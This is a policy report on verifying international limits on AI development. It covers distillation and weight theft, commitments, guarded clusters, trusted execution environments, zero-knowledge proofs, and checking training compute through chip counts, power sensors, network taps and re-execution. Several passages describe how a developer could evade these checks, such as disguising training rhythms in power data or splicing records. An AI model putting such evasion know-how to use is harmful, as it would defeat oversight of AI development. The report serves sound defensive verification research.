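A rival can often get some of the benefit of another company's model by paying for access and distilling it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

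Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, described the practice to senators in April (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She cited a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models.

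Toner told the senators that a rival can't steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation can supply training data and let a developer speed up or skip some stages, but the developer still has to train a model. She called models the companies' crown jewels and said training one costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief would avoid spending. She didn't discuss whether distillation makes stolen weights less valuable, but it should, since a rival can already buy part of what the theft would provide.

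Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be much greater for a narrow skill such as mathematics. Part of its evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

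Distillation requires a modest amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's models. Analysts disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that it contributed at most a little to that model, which was 95 days behind the proprietary frontier by Raschka's count. Toner also thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

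Unlike a paying customer, a rival who steals the weights can run the model unmonitored, remove its safeguards, train it further, and distil from it without a limit on queries. But a free model of similar ability will probably appear within a year, so most of the benefit has to come before then.

Distillation doesn't affect what an unreleased model's weights are worth to a rival, because nobody outside the company can send the model questions. A verifier may have to deal with these weights to test the model before release.

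### A ranking for two thieves

What a rival needs most depends on what it already has. Suppose a compute-rich thief has good engineers and as many chips as the developer it steals from. A compute-poor thief has perhaps a tenth as many chips, enough to run a stolen model but not to train an equal one.

A thief with little compute gains most from weights, because they replace a training run it lacks the compute to do. A thief with plenty of compute can train its own models and probably already has one nearly as good, so it gains more from ideas and software that would improve every later run. Training code is worth the most to this thief because it contains the data filters, the reinforcement learning environments, and the software for very large runs, which a thief with few chips would hardly use.

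Hyperparameters are also more useful to the thief with more compute, since good settings often change with the size of the run. The thief with less compute might get more from an architecture that lets models need less compute to train or run. A compute schedule is worth the least to both thieves because it doesn't help anyone build a model.

| Secret | Rank for compute-rich thief | Rank for compute-poor thief | What the placing rests on |
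|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 1 | 2 | Judgement; no study isolates its value |
| Data mixture | 2 | 3 | Partly data; the studies measure data quality as a whole, not proportions |
| Weights | 3 | 1 | Data on research costs and open-weight delays for the compute-poor thief; judgement for the compute-rich one |
| Hyperparameters | 4 | 5 | Judgement |
| Architecture | 5 | 4 | Partly data; the largest measured gain came from a design that is now public |
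| Compute schedule | 6 | 6 | Judgement |

Weights rank third on the assumption that the two developers' models are fairly close in capability. If the stolen model were far ahead of the compute-rich thief's own models, and especially if it could do much of the thief's research, weights would rank first in both columns. An unpublished architecture as important as the transformer would also rank well above fifth, but only its developer would know it existed.

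## How can a secret be checked without an inspector seeing it?

The training code and the data mixture are the most valuable secrets to a rival with plenty of chips. An inspector who reads either learns much of what makes it valuable, so developers would much rather have a machine check them. Four methods make that possible to some degree: commitments, computing clusters that both sides have vetted for running the checks, trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs. A serious scheme would probably combine several of them, and nearly all start with a commitment.

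### Committing to a file

To make a commitment, a developer runs a file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer keeps the file and gives the verifier the fingerprint, so that a machine can later recompute the fingerprint from the file and check that the two match.

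A fingerprint alone hides terabytes of weights well, but it does little to hide a data mixture. There are only 5,151 ways to divide 100% among three sources in whole percentages, so a rival could hash every one and see which matches. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random number to the table of percentages before hashing it, and keeps the number secret.

A developer can commit to a large file in a way that lets an inspector check one part without seeing the rest. Suppose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, is 2 terabytes. The developer cuts it into 2 million pieces of 1 megabyte and hashes each piece to get a fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that a piece belongs to the committed file, the developer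 reveals only that piece and 21 other fingerprints totaling 672 bytes. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the developer publish a single fingerprint covering the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights before training starts.

However, a commitment does not prove what the chips did, because a developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want the verifier to install a device on the cables between machines to hash the messages passing through. If the developer ran the committed job, rerunning it should produce the same messages and therefore the same hashes. The device handles secret data, so the developer needs good reason to believe that it releases only hashes.

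### A cluster that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that both the verifier and the developer help secure. The verifier supplies the chips, protects them from tampering and operates them, so it can believe the results. The developer controls the room and everything that leaves it, to keep its secrets inside. Its staff search people on their way out, watch what appears on the screens, and block stray cables and radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure around the room. A corrupt guard could still let something out, but developers already run that risk in their own data centres.

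The cluster could be on the developer's site or, as Harack (2026) suggests in *AI Verification*, in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Either way, the developer sends in the files it committed to earlier, and the cluster confirms that their fingerprints match. It then re-executes a sample of the recorded work or runs a test, and returns only "pass" or "fail". The developer can read the message before it goes any further. An optical splitter, which has no electronics, could give each side its own copy of everything that crosses the cluster's boundary.

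Re-execution works best on the same type of chip that did the original work. This is a problem if the verifier suspects that the chip's maker has hidden circuits in it that could falsify a result. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts. Imitating the suspect chip in software would be practical only for very small jobs, because one expert they interviewed estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip.

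Rounding is another difficulty, because AI chips do low-precision arithmetic in parallel, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the verifier accepts an approximate match, a cheat can hide something within the allowed difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that ordinary software for inference (running a finished model) produces results that a verifier can reproduce to the last bit, provided it knows the factors that affect them. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead of forcing exact repeatability at 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips.

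*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts repeat runs that don't match the original exactly. It measures how far honest runs differ across chips and rejects any result outside that range. The method adds 14.3% to the computation. But it doesn't keep training data private in a dispute, because the committee that repeats the work needs the data. Re-execution doesn't hide anything by itself, so secrecy has to come from the guarded room or the chip.

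### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare it to a black box that conceals the program, its inputs and its outputs except for whatever its designers chose to release. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. Both sides read the checking program and approve it.
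2. The developer encrypts its weights and the verifier encrypts its test questions, so that only the approved program on a particular chip can decrypt them.
3. The chip runs the program.
4. The chip signs the result with a secret key stored inside it. This signature is part of attestation, the process by which a chip identifies the code it runs.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a kind of check that hides the weights from the verifier and the questions from the developer. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models.

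The largest models don't fit in the protected area of one trusted execution environment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by checking small blocks of work. While a company fine-tunes a model (trains a finished model further) on ordinary chips, its software stores intermediate results at regular points and sends the customer fingerprints of those results. The customer later picks a block, such as four of the network's layers over three training steps, and a trusted execution environment recomputes only that block. The weights never leave the company's control. A treaty verifier could take the customer's place, but the paper does not analyze attacks on the environment itself, which are the attacks that matter most in a treaty.

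Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation depends on the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through things like timing and power use. The developer also owns the machine and can open it up. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chip lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the attacks its protection doesn't cover.

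### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer sends the verifier a file proving that a committed model produced a certain result, without revealing anything else about the model. The secret never leaves the developer's machines, and the verifier doesn't have to trust those machines.

This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids that are 10,000 numbers on each side takes about a trillion multiplications. To check a claimed answer C for A × B, a verifier can pick a random list r of 10,000 numbers, work out B × r, multiply the result by A, and compare that with C × r. This takes about 300 million multiplications, and a wrong answer has only a tiny chance of passing if the random numbers come from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge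 proofs use similar shortcuts on committed numbers, adding random values to hide them. The verifier learns that the two sides match without learning A, B or C.

The developer must do far more work to construct the proof than to perform the original calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving that the model had processed 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as running it.

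Newer systems have lower overhead. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) put the overhead at 70–95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Requiring proof of one reply in 10,000 would therefore add about 1% to the computing bill.

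*Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, though part of the difference comes from a faster chip, and its method doesn't yet hide the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only a sample of its layers, but tested that size only once.

Proofs that take little computation can leave secrets much less protected. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method where the developer commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals one random path through it, including the weights along that path. Roughly half of each 3.4-megabyte proof consists of weights and the fingerprints that authenticate them. After 10,000 proofs, a verifier might hold much of a 7-billion-parameter model.

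Song identifies a subtler problem with FlashProve and similar systems, which prove the behaviour of a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas the real model uses rounded decimals. The two sometimes disagree, and then an honest company can't produce a proof. These failures depend on the model's hidden calculations, so enough of them would reveal something about those calculations. Song's own design instead proves random blocks of the real calculation. With its standard settings, though, it would accept a reply even if just under half of the computation behind it were wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 per reply.

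### Why proving training is harder

A full proof of training has to cover every one of millions of steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that proving even one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead for full training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

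Some researchers avoid the problem by proving something narrower. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how a finished checkpoint scores on texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't tune the model to those texts. The amount of computation the proof needs doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof doesn't show anything about that run, such as how much compute it used.

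Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think sampling can make proofs about training practical. The developer would hash intermediate results as it trains. When the verifier later picks a step, the developer would repeat that step on ordinary chips and prove that randomly chosen numbers in the results are correct. They estimate an overhead of 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, excluding proof generation. In June 2026 they estimated that a working demonstration was about three years away. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include several of the largest models.

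*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a method that needs less computation than full proofs. The software fingerprints the weights and data at every step and replays a few randomly chosen steps. With it running, a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long to train. The method keeps the training method private, but its fast version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. That is a strong assumption when the trainer is a state.

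| What the method checks | Model size (parameters) | Measured or estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, with zkLLM | 7 billion | 249–341 times ordinary running | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Inference, with FlashProve | Large mixture-of-experts model | 71–93 times the time needed to read the prompt | Song |
| Inference, without hiding the weights | 32 billion | About 15–24 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Calculated from *Sable* |
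| A checkpoint's score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 7 billion | 5,000–11,100 times the step itself | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Training, by fingerprints and replay | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times ordinary training time | Liu and Sharma |
| Pretraining, by sampled proofs | 405 billion | 2–10% extra, plus the proofs; an estimate | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

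The computing overheads aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different chips and the systems prove different things. Still, proofs about inference are already practical for occasional checks, while nobody has demonstrated one for a large training run. An agreement that covered training and took effect soon would have to rely on guarded clusters or trusted execution environments.

### One checkpoint from start to finish

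Suppose a developer saves the 2-terabyte checkpoint described earlier, and the verifier later checks it in a guarded cluster on the developer's site.

1. Commitment. The training software hashes the checkpoint as it saves it, and the developer sends the verifier the 32-byte fingerprint. The developer has to keep an exact copy of the file, because without one it would fail a later check.
2. Sampling. Weeks later, the verifier picks this checkpoint at random from all those the developer has committed to.
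3. Delivery. The developer sends an encrypted copy into the cluster over a link that carries data only inwards. At 10 gigabits per second this takes about 27 minutes.
4. Checking. The cluster decrypts the file and recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches, the cluster runs a weapons test on the model, or repeats the training steps that led to the next checkpoint.
5. Verdict. The cluster produces one signed word, and the developer's staff read it before passing it on.
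6. Memory wipe. The cluster destroys the decryption key, overwrites its memory and shuts down. Any encrypted copy left on a drive is unreadable without the key.

The chips belong to the verifier, so the developer has only the verifier's assurance that the wipe worked. The developer would be sensible to insist that the drives stay in the room or be shredded. The verifier may want to take some of the equipment away to check it for tampering, so the two sides would have to agree on how to examine it inside the room.

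A zero-knowledge proof of the test result would make the delivery and the wipe unnecessary.

### What still leaks

A verdict of "pass" or "fail" carries one bit of information, so stealing weights through verdicts would be far too slow to be practical. But a hostile verifier could use seven verdicts to learn what share of a data mixture is computer code, to the nearest percentage point. It would ask whether the share is above 50%, then whether it is above 25% or 75%, depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Pass-or-fail answers therefore protect ideas only if the developer also limits what the verifier can ask.

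Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could enforce such limits, for instance by letting a test run the model but not read individual weights. The developer can't be allowed to see every question, because it could then train its model to pass. Harack adds that the questions in a biological weapons test may themselves be dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to approve the form of the test and the maximum number of verdicts, while the questions stay encrypted.

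The choice of tests can also reveal information. If the verifier bases each test on earlier results, anyone who sees the sequence can guess those results. If the verifier suddenly takes an interest in one checkpoint, the developer might also infer that an employee has talked. The verifier could avoid both problems by fixing the list of tests in advance, but it could not then follow up on anything suspicious.

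Timing reveals facts about the model and the developer's plans. On chips whose speed the verifier knows, a model that takes twice as long per token probably does about twice as much arithmetic. The cluster could hide this by releasing every verdict at a fixed hour. Sending fingerprints at every training step would disclose the compute schedule almost in real time. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues creates six fingerprints for each network layer at every step. If the developer published them separately, anyone could count them and divide by six to get the number of layers, so the developer should combine them first.

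The checking code may reveal what the developer's own code looks like. A cluster can repeat training only if it can run the training code, so the people who set it up have to know something about how that code works. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the auditor knows the architecture, because the proof follows the network's structure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the architecture in a private file and publish only its fingerprint. Baker and colleagues note that rules on how developers format their material would make general checking software easier to write. Such software wouldn't need adapting to each developer's code, but developers would have to convert their material to the required format.

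A failed check could mean cheating or an ordinary software fault. To find out which, someone usually has to look at error messages and intermediate results, which can expose code. Baker and colleagues discuss physically isolating the human auditors who see this material. They also suggest using AI agents instead, whose memory the two sides could wipe afterwards, but in 2025 they were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough.

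### Protection against a determined state

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown these protections would hold against a state determined to break them. A developer's government that broke them could fake a passing result, and a verifier's government could steal the secrets they were meant to hide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to advanced AI development, raised the same doubt in March 2026, warning in its *Summary* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Harack, who is more optimistic about commercial uses, wouldn't count on today's confidential computing (the industry's name for trusted execution environments) if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

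The record so far partly supports these doubts. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Makers often can't repair a flaw in the chip itself after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s, about the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost roughly $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Baker and colleagues consider separate checking equipment easier to secure than the developer's own AI chips, because its designers can put security ahead of speed and choose suppliers that the verifier trusts. Zero-knowledge proofs rely less on hardware, but they still need it when the claim is about training. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still depends on the device that monitors the network cables. That device would sit in the developer's data centre, where a state could tamper with it.

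## What must be observed to check a claim about training compute?

Inspectors can check some claims about training compute by counting chips, without accessing any secrets or using protected equipment. For other claims, they need a machine to go through the developer's training records. Which method they need depends mainly on how close the developer's chips could have come to the compute limit.

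### Two ways to count operations

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice. It is usually well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

The other method starts from the model:

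C ≈ 6ND

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This takes twice as much computation (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), which brings the total to about six operations per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that each token uses. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens needs about 3 × 10^26 operations.

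The hardware method covers everything the chips did, including work the developer didn't mention, while the model method covers one run and requires the developer to supply N and D. N, the parameter count, is a detail of the architecture. D, the size of the training data, is less sensitive than the data mixture, but most developers would still rather keep it private.

Even for an honest run, the number of operations the chips perform can differ from the total given by 6ND. Baker and colleagues point out that developers often recompute intermediate results because fetching stored ones would be slower. 6ND leaves out these repeated operations, so an agreement has to specify which total it limits.

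### What a chip count can prove

Suppose a developer installed 50,000 chips 100 days ago, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the most the chips can have done is:

50,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.6 × 10^26 operations.

At 35% utilisation they would have done 3 × 10^26, enough to train the model described above.

If the developer claims to have stayed under 10^27, the number of chips and the installation date prove it. The inspector doesn't need to know what the chips were doing, and the check touches none of the six secrets. (A rival might use the total to guess the size of a model.)

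If the developer claims to have stayed under 5 × 10^26, the chip count isn't enough to check the claim, because the chips could have passed that figure at 58% utilisation. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. The developer therefore needs to provide evidence of either its utilisation or the work the chips did.

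A chip count also works as proof only for a limited time. At full speed, these chips would pass 10^27 on day 116, and a developer with 500,000 of the same chips would pass it in under 12 days. The method can clear a small developer for months but is little help with the largest ones. A large developer could shorten the period being counted by declaring when a run started and stopped, but that would disclose part of its compute schedule, and the inspector would need evidence that the dates were true.

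Peak speed also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak of NVIDIA's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit. If the 2 × 10^15 in the example were a 16-bit figure and that chip also ran twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, the ceiling would double to 1.7 × 10^27 and the count would no longer prove the first claim. Inspectors have to use the peak for the fastest format the agreement counts.

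Inspectors could count the chips in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if inspectors had access to data centres, and that security cameras could then ensure that chips don't leave. A developer that doesn't want inspectors inside could remove any storage from the servers and send randomly chosen chips to a neutral site.

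### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter requires no access to files, but its readings alone can't establish utilisation, because operations use different amounts of energy. When Kimpson and colleagues tested an A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. It also depended on the values being multiplied, since multiplying zeros uses little energy. A developer that wanted to cheat could do the declared work in the way that uses the least energy, let the verifier assume it used more, and use the difference to power hidden work.

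They calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss, assuming that the declared work took place and that the verifier knew its number format. The upper bound was 1.16 times the most work the machine could do in the period at its peak speed for the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. There may be no real schedule that reaches this bound, but they constructed one that hid 0.41 on the same scale.

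The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. If the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware to measure the energy it needs, the bound drops to 0.34. But this works only if the verifier knows the chips' clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to establish that. If the verifier also makes assumptions about what the hidden work is and how much power an idle chip draws, the bound falls to 0.059.

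These figures come from individual chips, and Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a version for whole facilities. Applying them to the 50,000 chips anyway gives a rough idea of what they mean for a developer that declares 3 × 10^26 operations:

- At 1.16, the meter can't rule out another 10^27.
- At 0.34, it can't rule out another 2.9 × 10^26, so the total might be about 6 × 10^26 and the claim to be under 5 × 10^26 remains unproven.
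- At 0.059, the possible total is 3.5 × 10^26, which proves the claim.

Baker and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to estimate the best utilisation anyone could achieve. If engineers could show that no training job can exceed 50% utilisation on these chips, then no run could have exceeded 4.3 × 10^26, whatever the developer's actual utilisation was. The estimate could draw on known results from similar jobs and on theoretical models of the chips, but it would have wide error bars. A developer that had found a more efficient method would also have a reason not to disclose it.

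Even hourly energy readings reveal a developer's compute schedule, because they show when large jobs start and stop. Kimpson and colleagues report that researchers have recovered models' architectures and hyperparameters from finer sensor readings, such as a chip's magnetic emissions. The developer would therefore want the readings to go to an on-site machine that reports only a verdict, although a person could reasonably see a monthly energy total.

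### Network traffic

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they constantly exchange results, and a device on the cables, called a tap, can record what they send. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers much more practical than taps between individual chips, where the connections are faster and proprietary. Even between servers, traffic can reach 100 gigabytes per second at each tap, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap has to sample the traffic or process it immediately.

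The traffic can include parts of the weights, training data and instructions compiled from the training code, and someone who analysed enough of it could work out the architecture and hyperparameters. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted on a forum, proposes that the taps send the verifier only fingerprints, as the device described by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does. The developer would keep the traffic, with a list of which job each stretch belonged to. Later the verifier would pick stretches at random, and a machine inside the site would check them. The verifier would then receive only fingerprints of most of the secrets, and the machine would process the rest.

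The draft calls for enough evidence to identify every job, on the grounds that a training total reveals little about compliance with more detailed rules. A verifier may need less evidence to check a simple compute limit.

It is also unclear whether analyzing recorded traffic could confirm that a cluster ran only the declared code. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. If the chips encrypt their messages, the developer would have to give the checking equipment the key.

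### Repeating part of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking a developer's training records by repeating small parts of the run. He adapted a method called proof of learning, which other researchers had designed so that a developer could prove it had trained a particular model. His scheme works roughly like this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the weights in its memory and records a fingerprint of the copy. If the moments were predictable, a cheat could swap in other weights beforehand.
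2. For every run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the hyperparameters, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints. The verifier receives only fingerprints of it.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and collect the recorded fingerprints. The developer has to match each one to a transcript.
4. A trusted cluster repeats the training between some pairs of checkpoints, checks the transcript against the agreed rules and reports only a verdict.

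A verifier can examine a small sample of chips because a large run uses so many of them. Shavit calculated that for a company with 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, examining about 60 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the threshold, since weights recorded before a run reaches the threshold aren't evidence of a violation. A stricter verifier can halve the threshold it uses in the calculation.

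Similar arithmetic applies to the transcript. If 1% of its segments are false, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give the verifier just a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

A longer run doesn't require more checks, but the checks take more computation. The 50,000 chips used 5 million chip-days in total. If the developer divides the run into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 150,000 chip-days, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips for five months. With a million segments, the same 300 checks would take a day and a half. But a million checkpoints of 2 terabytes each would fill 2 million terabytes, and an exact repeat needs other data too. The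 developer could store only occasional checkpoints, fingerprint the others and recreate any that the verifier picks, provided it can reproduce its training exactly.

Shavit's design relies on software inside the developer's own chips, which a state might be able to tamper with. Baker and colleagues describe a version that uses separate equipment. Trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work, and sensors help establish whether that work accounts for all the time the developer's chips were busy. Baker and colleagues also extend the method to inference, where the trusted chips rerun randomly chosen prompts, and to other computing such as physics simulations.

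Successfully repeating segments of a training run doesn't prove that the whole record is genuine, because a developer could join records from two separate runs and present them as one. If one of 10,000 segments contains the false join, checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. The verifier therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Other tests require the starting weights and the order of the training data to be random, or check that each checkpoint shows the strongest memorization of the data used most recently.

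The developer could also write training code that copies finished weights hidden in the data instead of learning from the data, and rerunning it would give the expected result. Or the developer could cover for hidden work by declaring the same job twice, or by declaring calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to follow a standard structure and searching declarations for duplicates. They acknowledge that these defences are rules of thumb with only limited experimental testing, so a developer may find a way round them.

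The table sets out which secrets each check uses and how far it exposes them.

| Check | Secrets it uses | Highest level of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | None | Untouched |
| Power and other sensors | Compute schedule; possibly architecture and hyperparameters | A machine, if raw readings stay on the site |
| Network traffic | All except the compute schedule, which the timing of fingerprints can reveal | A machine for sampled traffic; a fingerprint for the rest |
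| Training records with re-execution | All six | A machine for sampled segments; a fingerprint for the rest |

### Telling training from other work

A limit on training compute doesn't apply to computing that serves customers, so a developer could hide training by claiming that its chips were running inference for customers. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use should help expose this lie, because training on a given number of tokens takes three times as much energy as inference on them. But an energy meter doesn't measure how many tokens were processed, and inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy as the training.

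The pattern of power use over time is a better clue. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls at that pace. Inference has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. With a 1% false alarm rate and a meter that took two readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations.

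They also tried eight ways of hiding the beat. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, models trained this way needed 93–267% more compute to learn as much, which would be a serious drawback for a cheat who is short of chips. However, the power readings were simulated, and other jobs with a regular cycle could also set off the detector.

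Another method looks for anything unlike the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was answering prompts or idle. He used only those recordings to teach a program what declared work looks like. The program then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

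A developer could defeat this by secretly training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the program missed one of the hidden runs entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control what the chip does during the recordings. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless. The experiment used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and didn't test cheats who adapt to the detector.

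Programs that learn from labelled examples of training have a different weakness, which is that they can miss disguised training. According to Kimpson, the one that Rahman and Tajdari built was 98% accurate on ordinary jobs but caught only 43% of training under the most effective disguise.

None of these methods can distinguish a permitted research experiment from part of a forbidden run, because both are training. Sensors may be able to show that a supposed inference cluster is training something, but the verifier needs other evidence to find out how large the run is.

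An agreement could instead make large runs impractical on certain chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. If the outside link carried 100 megabits per second, it could transmit about 3 million tokens of text a second. But a training step for a model with 1 trillion parameters might require the group to send 2 terabytes of adjustments, which would take 44 hours. A run can need thousands or even millions of steps. A group working alone at 35% utilisation would perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need any of the developer's secrets. New training methods that exchange less data could weaken the restriction.

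### Compute spread over many runs

A developer limited to 5 × 10^26 operations per training run could train a model for 3 × 10^26, stop, and start another run of the same size from the resulting weights. Each run would comply, but the model would have received 6 × 10^26 operations. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random numbers generated by a public formula, so the verifier can confirm that the model had no earlier training. That would rule out ordinary post-training, which starts from an existing model. A more practical rule would let the developer continue from earlier weights but count the compute used to produce them toward the limit. The verifier would then need fingerprints linking each model to its predecessor.

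Because final training runs take up only a minority of research computing, an honest developer could use many times the limit in total without any single run coming near it. A chip count can't show that each run stayed under the limit, so a busy research company may have to submit records of its experiments as well as its final runs. Those records would reveal which ideas the company had tried, which makes it especially important that only a machine reads them.

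Several companies could also each contribute some of their chips to one forbidden run. Shavit proposes treating them as a single developer when choosing which chips to inspect. He estimated that monitoring the world for runs of 10^25 operations, with 10 million chips in existence, would require 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each could examine 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

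### Reinforcement learning

The formula C ≈ 6ND works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model may generate many more tokens than it learns from. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, because there is no backward pass. If a model with 1 trillion parameters generates 100 trillion tokens and trains on the best 10 trillion, generation takes 2 × 10^26 operations and training takes 6 × 10^25. A developer that counted only the tokens it trained on would leave out more than three-quarters of the total, so the agreement has to specify whether generation counts.

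It is also harder to check, because the chips that generate attempts run inference and could be in a separate building that the developer describes as serving customers. Sensors there would correctly detect inference. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose would let the finished text out, but they would delay the updated weights that the generating chips regularly need.

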